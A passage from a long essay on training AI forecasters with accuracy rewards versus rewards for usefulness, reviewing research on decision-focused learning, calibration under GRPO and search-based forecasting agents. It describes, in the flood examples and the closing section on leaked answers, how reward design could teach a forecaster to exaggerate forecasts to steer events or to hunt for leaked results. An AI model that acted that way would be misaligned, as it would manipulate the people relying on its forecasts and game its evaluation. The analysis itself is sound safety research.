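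A Brier score on the published forecast would fail here, as it did with the bank run. The forecast of 0.4 cuts the chance of a flood to 0.1, so its average penalty is 0.18, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast. On an old resolved question, where the forecast can't change the 0.3 chance, the same forecast would have an average penalty of 0.22.

The owner in this story uses the wrong threshold. Clearing the channel leads to an average cost of 15, so it is worthwhile whenever the risk without it is above 0.15. An honest forecaster could give two probabilities, 0.3 if nobody clears the channel and 0.1 if somebody does. A decision layer could then compare the average costs, 30 without clearing and 15 with it, and recommend clearing. This saves the owner as much as the exaggerated forecast does, without a usefulness reward.

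The two probabilities are hard to learn because each past flood season shows what happened with the channel cleared or with it blocked, never both. If owners tend to clear channels when the river is already high, floods may be more common after clearing than when channels are left blocked. A forecaster that learned only this correlation would advise against clearing, even though clearing reduces the risk of flooding.

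### When training for the decision helps

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to. Researchers usually apply it to fairly small statistical models, for problems such as choosing delivery routes or stock levels. When the action doesn't affect the predicted event, the training signal is a decision-cost reward. Training this way can lead to better decisions than training for accuracy when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere.

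Suppose the river is low, medium or high equally often, and floods follow on 10% of low days, 15% of medium days and 80% of high days. A very simple model's forecasts have to rise in a straight line from low to high. The table compares two such lines, the one with the best expected Brier score and one that leads to the best decisions for the shop owner, whose threshold for putting up barriers is again 0.2.

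| River level | True chance | Most accurate line | A line that suits the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The most accurate line overstates the risk on medium days, so the owner spends 20 to avoid an average loss of 15. The other line is much less accurate, but it leads the owner to the right decision in all three cases and cuts the average daily cost from 16.7 to 15. With that line, however, the neighbour who acts at 0.5 would do nothing on high-river days and lose an average of 80, when protection would have cost 50.

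A model that could choose the three forecasts separately would have no such conflict. Accuracy training would lead it to the true chances, which are right for both the owner and the neighbour. Statisticians call a model well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the truth, and misspecified if none does, as with the straight line.

In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show that accuracy training can even lead to better decisions than decision training when the model is well specified. In their simplest example, the right decision flips at an unknown cut-off, which each method has to estimate from noisy data. Accuracy training uses the size of every observation to estimate it. Decision training only compares the total costs of possible cut-offs, which are the same for any two cut-offs between the same neighbouring data points.

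In this example, the average excess cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/n with accuracy training, where n is the number of observations, and to 1/n^(2/3) with decision training. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as much data with accuracy training and about 32 times as much with decision training.

Hu and colleagues also ran a test closer to a practical problem, finding the cheapest route across a five-by-five grid whose 40 links had uncertain costs. They compared ordinary least-squares prediction, which trains for accuracy, with a decision-focused method by Elmachtoub and Grigas, using up to 1,000 training examples and three kinds of model. With a correctly specified model, accuracy training led to better routes. With a model that was too simple, decision-focused training did better, though its routes could still be poor. With a flexible model that didn't exactly contain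 the truth, accuracy training again did better, and its results were only slightly worse than with the correct model.

Those results concern costs that are linear in the decision. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove a similar pattern for a broad class of nonlinear problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With a well-specified model and enough data, accuracy training is less likely than usefulness training to exceed any given level of excess cost, but the order reverses when the model is misspecified.

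Almost every real model is at least slightly wrong, so researchers have studied how wrong a model must be before decision-focused training beats accuracy training. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) find that accuracy training can still be better at avoiding large losses when the model is nearly right. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare the model's flaw with the noise in the data. Accuracy training gives the best decisions when the flaw is small relative to the noise and the worst when it is large. When the two are similar, decision-focused training has less systematic error but varies more from one dataset to another, and either method can give better decisions. As data accumulates, the noise shrinks and a fixed flaw matters more.

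Lan and colleagues also include a method that skips the forecast and picks whichever decision would have worked best in the past data. When the model is badly flawed, this method beats both kinds of training. So the conditions that most favour decision-focused training may also favour skipping the forecast, at least when the data are rich enough to choose the action directly.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a result that fits the same pattern. It compares two decision-focused methods on simulated transport problems, with both limited to linear predictions. The method that trained on the exact decision rule it would later use made equal or better decisions, even though the other method's predictions were more accurate. The two performed about equally when the problem was small and the true relationship was linear, and the gap was clearer with curved relationships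 or larger problems.

Large language models are much more flexible than a straight line, which suggests that AI forecasters would gain less from decision-focused training. Buja and colleagues also expected scores focused on one threshold to help simple, biased models most and flexible ones less. But these theorems don't cover reinforcement learning on language models. They assume independent data and a training method that finds the best parameters, whereas a short fine-tuning run may leave a model far from the best forecaster it could become. A usefulness reward might still help if the remaining errors were near a customer's threshold. A weighted proper score could target the same errors and would still reward honest forecasts everywhere else.

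### Serving many decision makers at once

An AI forecaster may have thousands of users whose costs its developer never learns. Hu and colleagues point out that a separate prediction is useful here because users can inspect it and reuse it when the constraints on a decision change. Two lines of computer science research try to guarantee that one predictor can serve many users.

Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration in 2021 for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, where full calibration is very demanding. If a forecaster gives probabilities for ten election candidates, full calibration requires that, for each combination of ten probabilities it gives, the candidates win at those rates. The data needed to check this grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Decision calibration only requires the forecasts to give a chosen class of users, such as everyone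 who picks from at most five actions, correct estimates of their average losses. Zhao and colleagues show that, for users with a limited number of actions, a correction after training can achieve this with a manageable amount of data.

The other idea, also from 2021, is omniprediction, introduced by Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues. An omnipredictor is trained without knowledge of any user's costs. Each user then applies a simple rule to its forecasts, much as the shop owner applies a threshold. The results are guaranteed to be nearly as good as those of the best model in some comparison class, even if that model was chosen specifically for this user's costs.

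In the river example, the comparison class could be all straight lines. An omnipredictor would then have to serve the shop owner about as well as the line in the last column, and the neighbour about as well as the neighbour's best line. An omnipredictor may be more complex than the models it is compared with, so a table of the three true chances would meet both requirements even if no single line could.

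Gopalan and colleagues obtain omnipredictors through multicalibration, which means calibration within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. For the river, checking the forecasts separately at each level would be enough. On medium days the most accurate line gives a 35% chance of a flood, but floods happen on only 15% of those days, so the correction lowers the forecast to 15%. The owner then stops wasting money on medium days, although nobody used the owner's costs in training.

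This gives developers another way to fix a forecaster whose errors hurt particular customers. They can look for groups of questions on which it is miscalibrated and correct those forecasts, using only the questions' outcomes. But recalibration can't recover information that the forecaster never used. A model that ignored river levels, for example, would need better inputs or more training.

Neither guarantee, in its basic form, covers the blocked channel, because both assume that acting on a forecast doesn't change the event. When actions can change the event, users need to know what would happen under each option.

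### Whether agents will replace forecasters

Even if accurate forecasts are enough for good decisions, customers may prefer a system that decides and acts for them. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this preference makes a world of pure tool AIs unstable. Tool AIs only calculate and report, while agent AIs also act, and Gwern thinks agents will be both more economically competitive and more intelligent.

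Gwern's economic argument is that people want results, and advice is only a step towards them. An investor wants profit more than an excellent stock tip, and a person may act on the tip too slowly to profit from it. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed. Gwern also cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to choosing recommendations with reinforcement learning.

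The intelligence argument is that actions improve predictions. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that is given a fixed dataset. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever actions help.

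That proof compares the best possible systems. Gwern notes that it assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is unhelpful, and with limited data the result can differ. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the method that trained directly on decisions often made worse decisions than the one that trained on predictions. Training on something short of the final result, which Gwern calls a "surrogate or irrelevant loss function", can therefore lead to better decisions.

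Others reply that tools and agents will specialise. Prediction on large fixed datasets may supply most of a system's intelligence, with a fairly thin layer that plans and acts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as an opposing view, Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. Letting a program choose its own training examples, one of Gwern's cases of useful agency, also gives it far less autonomy than letting it run a company.

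The specialisation argument is compatible with heavy demand for agents, as long as developers can put the agency in the outer layer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers may not have this much control, because AIs tend to behave more like agents as they are trained to be more effective. It also argues that companies are deliberately pursuing agency because their users want it.

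Applied to AI forecasters, Gwern's argument combines three changes that developers can make separately. They can connect an accurate forecaster to a program that trades or places orders, which gives the customer an agent but doesn't change the forecaster's reward. They can let the forecaster search for evidence and still reward it only for accuracy. Or they can reward it for the results of the actions, and only this change needs a usefulness reward.

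The case for that last change is weak when actions don't affect the event. Once a question resolves, the developer can calculate how every possible forecast would have scored and, if the costs are known, what every possible action would have cost. Trying out actions reveals nothing more. AlphaGo's situation was different because each of its moves changed the rest of the game.

The case for a usefulness reward is stronger when actions change the event being forecast. Nobody knows how viewers would have responded to a video that YouTube didn't recommend, or whether the river would have flooded with the channel clear. A system that tries different actions can learn things that no archive of resolved questions contains. The commercial argument for usefulness rewards is strongest in these cases, but so is the safety objection, because a reward for results can teach a forecaster to steer events.

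## Experiments that train forecasters on accuracy alone

In theory, accurate probabilities serve most users well. The practical question is whether developers can get them by rewarding accuracy alone. In the simplest experiments, researchers collect news about each question beforehand and put it in the prompt. The model doesn't look for evidence itself, so training only changes how it turns that news into a probability. This has worked for models of quite different sizes, although small choices in the training program can spoil the result.

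### Yes-or-no questions

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date when it was still open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer without a usable probability received the worst possible score. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize the results.

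They then tested it on 1,265 questions, with every forecast dated after the last training question had resolved. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, with the forecasts sorted into ten groups.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
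| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained with about 100,000 more, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best version beat o1, a reasoning model that Turtel and colleagues think was 10 to 100 times larger, but stayed far behind the market. It used both extra training on machine-written questions and combined answers, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Turtel and colleagues advertise the model's value with a simulated trading profit of $52 on bets costing $433.

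The forecasting company Mantic did something similar with a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It describes the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Search agents first researched about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and a program calculated the probability from these. The reward was again the Brier score.

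Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, using a rescaled log score that gives 0 for a 50% forecast and 100 for full confidence in the correct outcome. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Forecasting 18.8% on every question, the share that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

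Evidence mattered more than training. Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training improved the model by only 3 points, and it never matched the untrained model that had them. But the trained model made different errors from the other models, which made it valuable in combination with them. The best mixture of five answers consisted of two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

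In Mantic's test, unlike the Polymarket one, the model could have picked up facts during training about how the test events turned out. The training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions from the second quarter of 2025, so some training prompts contained news from after the test events.

### Open-ended questions

On a yes-or-no question, a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of guessing right, so training may reinforce bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, gave this as one reason to use open-ended questions instead. One of these questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names one person and gives a probability that this answer is right. A second language model then checks the name.

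They score a right answer as 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one as −q². They call this a Brier score, although here higher is better and an answer given with zero confidence always scores 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right, honesty (q = p) is the best policy and earns on average

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p²

This reward gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. After training on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

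Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a right answer. The average reward becomes p² + p, or 0.11 for the same guess. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly. Rewarding only right answers and ignoring q was much worse. The resulting probabilities scored below zero, so the model would have done better to state zero confidence every time.

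In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward of one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty on q, favours a forecaster giving the most likely answer and honestly stating its confidence in that answer. Chandak and colleagues started from the same formula, so their final reward counts correctness twice.

The proof extends to other bounded proper scores but not to the log score. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model honestly reports 50% confidence, its average reward with the log score is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model does better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence, for a reward of 0. With the Brier score, the average reward is 0.25 for the honest answer and still 0 for the wrong one.

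Damani and colleagues also tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions that require combining facts from several passages. When trained on correctness alone, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error to 0.03, and the model answered 62.1% correctly.

Chandak and colleagues trained their final model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions that other models generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For the Metaculus questions, they based the reward on the Brier score only. On 302 open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025, the model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is 15 times its size, though several larger models named the right answer more often.

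The quality of the questions mattered as much as the reward. More than 40% of the selected draft questions contained their own answers, and training on 30,000 unfiltered drafts made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. The form of the questions mattered too. In a smaller comparison, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved open-ended forecasts, and training on 20,000 open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts.

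### Five proper scores, five forecasters

All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast. In a 2026 study, Turtel and colleagues tested whether it still matters which one a developer uses. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, for the same number of steps, and changed only the score.

Besides the Brier and log scores, they used Beta(2,8), which gives most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives most weight to probabilities near 0.5. The fifth, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast.

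The table gives the results on the 965 questions held out for testing, with five answers to each. The ranking column shows how often a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the average length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error | Ranking | Length |
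|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training on each of the five scores improved the model by more than chance would explain. The models trained on the first four scores have similar Brier scores but differ in calibration, ranking and how much they write. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it gives a threshold of 0.1 less than a thousandth of the weight it gives 0.5. Most of these questions resolved "no", so much of the skill is in telling a 5% chance from a 20% one, which Beta(8,8) barely rewards.

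Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each improvement into three sources: bias (a tendency to forecast too high or too low), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and information (how well the forecasts track what will happen). By this estimate, training on the Brier score and training on the log score each cut the original model's Brier score by about 10%. Reduced bias accounted for about 6 percentage points of the cut in both cases. Most of the rest came from better information in the Brier-trained model (3.7 points) and from lower noise in the log-trained model (2.6 points).

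Averaging many forecasts cancels out much of the noise, so a customer who does this may prefer the better-informed model. A customer who acts on a single forecast may prefer the steadier one.

The five-way comparison used only one training run per score, and results vary between runs even with the same score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log conditions three times each, the Brier-trained models had test scores from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the first four trained models in the table. The two conditions also switched order, with log training averaging 0.1651 and Brier training 0.1662, and their ranking ability was identical. The difference in information and noise remained, which makes it the study's most reliable finding, though it comes from a single model and dataset.

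Training on a particular score also did not reliably produce the best model by that score. On Beta(2,8), the log-trained model did slightly better than the model trained on Beta(2,8), although the order changed when each model gave one answer per question. The model trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five on that score. The theory allows a developer to choose a proper score that suits customers who act at low probabilities, but these runs give no firm evidence that those customers would notice a difference.

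Strict properness determines which forecast scores best in the long run, but not how strongly each error changes the model during training or how the model will forecast after 200 training steps. Customers therefore learn little about a forecaster from knowing that its developer used "a proper score".

### How the training step can undo the score

A larger problem is that standard GRPO divides by the spread (standard deviation) of a group's rewards, which can make a dishonest forecast the target. For large groups, *AlphaBet* calculates this target by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards the group would have if that outcome occurred, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

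Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if it happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. The effective target is

(0.9/0.1) / (0.9/0.1 + 0.1/0.4) = 9/9.25 ≈ 0.97

The model is now learning to say 97% when the honest answer is 90%. With equal spreads, the target would have stayed at 0.9.

The error feeds on itself. Suppose the model's forecasts all lie close to some probability p. Under the Brier score, small differences between them change the reward in proportion to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't, so the two spreads are in that ratio. Putting this into the formula gives

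target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecasts

where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.6 and the forecasts are already honest, the target is 0.69. Once the forecasts reach 0.69, the target moves to 0.77, and then to 0.84. The log score leads to the same equation. Unless the true chance is exactly 0.5, the target keeps running ahead of the forecasts, towards certainty.

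In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this behaviour in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own true chance. They used the log score and allowed forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to 0.99 for every kind of event with a true chance above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every kind below 0.5, giving a calibration error of 0.239. Removing the division cut the error to 0.002. Two other common reinforcement learning methods that don't use the division also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

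They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model, with and without the division, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell's pattern of gene activity. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. But the two versions' forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% about equally often, 67% and 68% of the time, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem. The problem would still affect users. The shop owner who should put up flood barriers at a true risk of 0.3 would see a forecast of 0.01 and leave the shop unprotected.

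Turtel and colleagues had seen signs of this in their 2025 experiment. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Some of these extreme forecasts were clearly wrong. For example, the model gave a probability of exactly 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with the French president.

*AlphaBet* reports a similar test on a larger model that searches for its own evidence. Its Brier score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Training on that score gave a test score of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without. Training on the log score instead gave 0.779 and 0.687. Some of the first gap came from unusable answers, which were more common with the division, but the forecasts were also worse on questions that both models answered properly. The two models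 did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was correct. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, although in these runs it made the model overconfident.

Removing the division doesn't prevent every loss of calibration. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model against each game's result failed, and they blame two other causes: a single result is a noisy target, and the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

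They solved this by comparing each forecast with the share of past games in which a team in a similar position went on to win. If the true chance of winning is 0.3, a single result can only be 0 or 1, but the win rate over 100 similar positions will typically be between about 0.25 and 0.35. They also avoided training the model's reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. When it answered directly, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

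This is still an accuracy reward, since it depends only on forecasts and past results. But it needs a large record of similar cases, which exists for football but not for a suspension of US tariffs on India. In the studies of news events, training improved calibration even though each question had only one result, so noisy results don't always prevent training from working.

### Which additions keep honesty the best policy

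Real training programs add other terms to the score, such as penalties for badly formatted answers. *AlphaBet* proves that these penalties do not change the best forecast, assuming that some best-scoring forecaster can also pass every format check. The penalties can still affect what the model learns during training.

The size of the penalty for a missing answer also matters. A well-calibrated forecaster's expected Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the forecast is 50%. If a missing answer also received a penalty of 0.25, such a forecaster would have no reason to skip a question, but an overconfident model with an average penalty of 0.3 would score better by not answering. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in both studies by penalizing an unusable answer at least as heavily as the worst possible forecast.

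Limiting extreme scores can reward dishonest forecasts. *AlphaBet* describes a version of the log score that stays finite by treating any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.0005. A forecast of 0 then scores the same as an honest one if the event happens and slightly better if it doesn't, so the score is no longer proper. With the clipping that Turtel and colleagues used in 2026, the two forecasts tie whether or not the event happens. The incentive to lie under the *AlphaBet* version is tiny, but it applies to the rare disasters for which some users most want a forecast.

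Many reinforcement learning programs also penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. This changes which forecast is best, because the model must trade accuracy against staying close to its old answers. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out in 2026 for that reason. A weak penalty may do little harm, since Bereket and Leskovec kept one in the gene experiment and still got a calibration error of 0.036.

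Bonuses for good explanations are riskier. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched into Chinese mid-sentence. They added penalties for this and for missing explanations, and their scoring program could give extra reward for the quality of an explanation. With such a bonus, honest forecasting is still the best strategy only if the bonus doesn't depend on the number the model forecasts. If the grader finds confident arguments more convincing, the model can gain by becoming more confident. If the grader is a customer, the bonus is an effect reward.

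The extra point for a correct open-ended answer is safer, because a checker awards it by comparing the answer with what happened. It also makes the forecaster more useful, since readers learn more from a named candidate with a 10% chance than from "Unknown". Developers can therefore address at least some complaints about usefulness without rewarding the effects of a forecast.

### What these experiments say about safety

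Published studies that train forecasters with reinforcement learning normally use accuracy rewards, and these rewards work. Mantic and Lightning Rod Labs (the company behind both studies by Turtel and colleagues) have commercial reasons to want useful forecasts, but they too trained on proper scores in these experiments.

Researchers give practical reasons for training forecasters this way. Chandak and colleagues use past events because waiting for new ones to resolve is too slow. This also makes the training consequence-invariant, but nobody did it for safety. A developer who found a faster or more profitable source of feedback would find no reason in these papers to refuse it.

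None of the experiments tests whether accuracy-only training makes a model less inclined to steer events, because the forecasts could not affect the events in the test questions. A direct test would train one copy of a model on accuracy and another on the effects of its forecasts, then ask both copies questions like the bank run, where any of several answers would come true if published. If the accuracy-trained copy showed no preference among those answers and the other copy did, that would be evidence that the safeguard works.

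## Training forecasters that search for their own evidence

Most of the models in those experiments forecast from news that a separate program had collected, which limits what training can achieve. ivy0's *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, which grew out of an Oxford thesis, reports that accuracy rose with training and then levelled off at a point that depended on how much information the prepared summaries contained. Tournament results also suggest that research matters. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that the best bots in a Fall 2025 contest gained about as much from added search and procedure as from nine months of progress in the underlying models.

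The obvious next step is to let the model gather evidence during training. It writes a search query, reads some of the results, perhaps runs a calculation, and decides when it has enough information to forecast. The reward can still be a Brier score on the final probability, but reinforcement learning applies that score to everything the model wrote in the attempt, so it trains the model's actions as well as its forecasts. If attempts that start by looking up a central bank's meeting dates tend to end in better forecasts, training makes that query more likely.

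Rewarding forecasters on results assigns credit to individual searches only crudely. A pointless query in a lucky attempt gets the same credit as a useful one, and only averaging over many questions separates them. Xu and colleagues list this weak credit for intermediate actions among the method's main drawbacks.

### A web that stops at the forecast date

Today's web contains the answers to last year's questions, so a model can't simply search it while training on them. *AlphaBet*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon, replaces the web with an archive of dated English-language news articles. The model can search the archive, which returns only articles dated no later than the forecast date, and open any article the search has just returned. It can also run Python code, without a network connection, for jobs such as projecting a running total to a deadline.

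The training set contains 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model forecasts each one as of three to ten different dates, which gives 3,965 forecasting tasks in total. For an event that resolved at the end of January, the dates might include 3, 10 and 24 January. All forecasts for an event are scored against the same result, but the best forecast changes from date to date because the archive grows.

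ivy0 built a rougher version from old Wikipedia revisions, saved copies of web pages, a news service, and financial and search-trend data cut off at the right date. The resulting model won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus contests in March 2026. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that search habits learned in a replayed past carry over to the present.

*AlphaBet* tested its models on two question sets, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, covering events from March to May 2026. All the trained models in the table started from GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. The scores use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

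| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on prepared evidence | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| Trained to search, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained to search, several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training with search and several dates cut the untrained model's score by about 14% on both sets of questions. The model's top choice on Forecast-Dojo was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. The trained model was still well behind the crowd. On a geometric average, it gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

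Training on several dates per event instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

The third row of the table is a reproduction of Chandak and colleagues' method, which trains a model on prepared evidence. When this model was given search tools for the test, it made 8.3 calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It also scored worse than the untrained model on Forecast-Dojo, partly because it names only one answer and the scoring program has to spread the remaining probability evenly over the others.

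### Finding evidence and judging it

A forecaster that searches can miss important articles or draw the wrong probability from the ones it finds. *AlphaBet* proves that, under a strictly proper score, the forecaster's expected loss compared with an ideal forecaster is exactly the sum of the losses from these two errors, which the paper calls the information gap and the reporting gap.

Suppose that for half of a group of yes-or-no questions, the full archive supports a probability of 0.9, and for the other half it supports 0.3. A model that misses the decisive articles can't tell the two halves apart, so its best available forecast is 0.6. In fact it reports 0.7. With the ordinary Brier score, the information gap is the average squared distance between 0.6 and what the archive supports:

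(0.9 − 0.6)²/2 + (0.3 − 0.6)²/2 = 0.09

The reporting gap is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, which brings the total loss to 0.10. Better judgment could remove at most a tenth of this loss, and removing the rest requires better searching.

The proof assumes that nothing the forecaster does changes the outcome or the archive. A replayed archive guarantees this, because the events are over and the articles are already written.

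*AlphaBet* measured the two kinds of improvement separately by saving the articles the model found before and after training, then giving them to models that could not search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
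| GLM-4.5-Air, trained to search | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The articles found after training improved every reader's forecasts, by 0.011 to 0.016. The model had therefore learned to find generally useful evidence, not just articles that suited its own way of forecasting. Its judgment improved more than its searching, because the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had identical articles.

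Only about a fifth of the improvement in this test came from better searching, which gives modest support to Gwern's argument that systems become more capable by choosing their own data. Having any articles helped much more than having better ones, and the untrained model could already find useful articles. A developer who trained only the final judgment might keep most of the benefit. But the comparison with a model trained on prepared evidence doesn't settle this, because that model also trained on different questions in a different answer format.

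### Notes for later dates

In one version of the *AlphaBet* system, the model keeps a notebook. After each forecast it records its current view, the supporting evidence and any open questions, then reads these notes at the next date. This version scored slightly worse than the one without a notebook, at 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.545 on FutureX.

This is probably because the model's work on each date is rewarded only with that date's score. If the model notes on 3 January that a court will rule on the 20th, the note may greatly improve its forecast on the 24th, but that improvement does not increase the reward for the work done on 3 January. *AlphaBet* leaves the remedy to future work. One option is to include later dates' scores in the reward for each date's work, so that training can reinforce useful notes.

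This would also train the model to act now for a later reward. The risk is small when training replays an archive, because the model can affect only its own future forecasts. But if its forecasts of unresolved events are published, it could change which forecasts are rewarded.

Suppose a town has a 0.3 chance of flooding this season, and a model publishes five forecasts of it. If the model honestly forecasts 0.3 each time, its average Brier penalty is 0.21 per forecast, or 1.05 in total. If its first forecast is 0.7 instead, residents clear the drains and the chance falls to 0.1. That first forecast then has an average penalty of 0.45, so a reward for it alone would discourage the exaggeration. But the model can honestly forecast 0.1 the other four times, with an average penalty of 0.09 each, which brings the total to 0.81. A model rewarded for the whole series would therefore learn to exaggerate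 at the start, even though every reward was a Brier score.

### Leaked answers

A search tool that uses a dated archive may still show the model the result it is supposed to predict, because a publisher may have updated an old page after the event or an article may carry the wrong date. Xu and colleagues distinguish this leak from a second kind, in which the model already learned the result during its original training. Choosing events that happened after the model's release prevents only the second kind.

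Such leaks occur. *AlphaBet* removed FutureX questions whose answers were already visible at the forecast date, and its Forecast-Dojo data excludes cases with known date errors or articles that reveal the result. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* gives its model the lowest possible reward for a few violations, including using a leaked outcome.

Leaks matter more when the model chooses its own searches. A leaked article in a prepared summary spoils one question, but a model that searches can learn which kinds of query tend to find answers, and an accuracy reward will strongly reinforce those queries. On the scale from 0 to 2, forecasting 0.3 for an event with a 0.3 chance gives an average penalty of 0.42, while a model that has seen the answer can get 0. Finding the answer to three such questions in every hundred would reduce the average penalty by 0.013,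 about as much as all the legitimate improvement in searching that *AlphaBet* measured.

A model trained this way would look like an excellent forecaster until it was asked a question whose answer it couldn't look up. This could happen even if no one set out to reward cheating, because looking up the result is the best way to score well on accuracy whenever the environment permits it.

### Training on events that are still open

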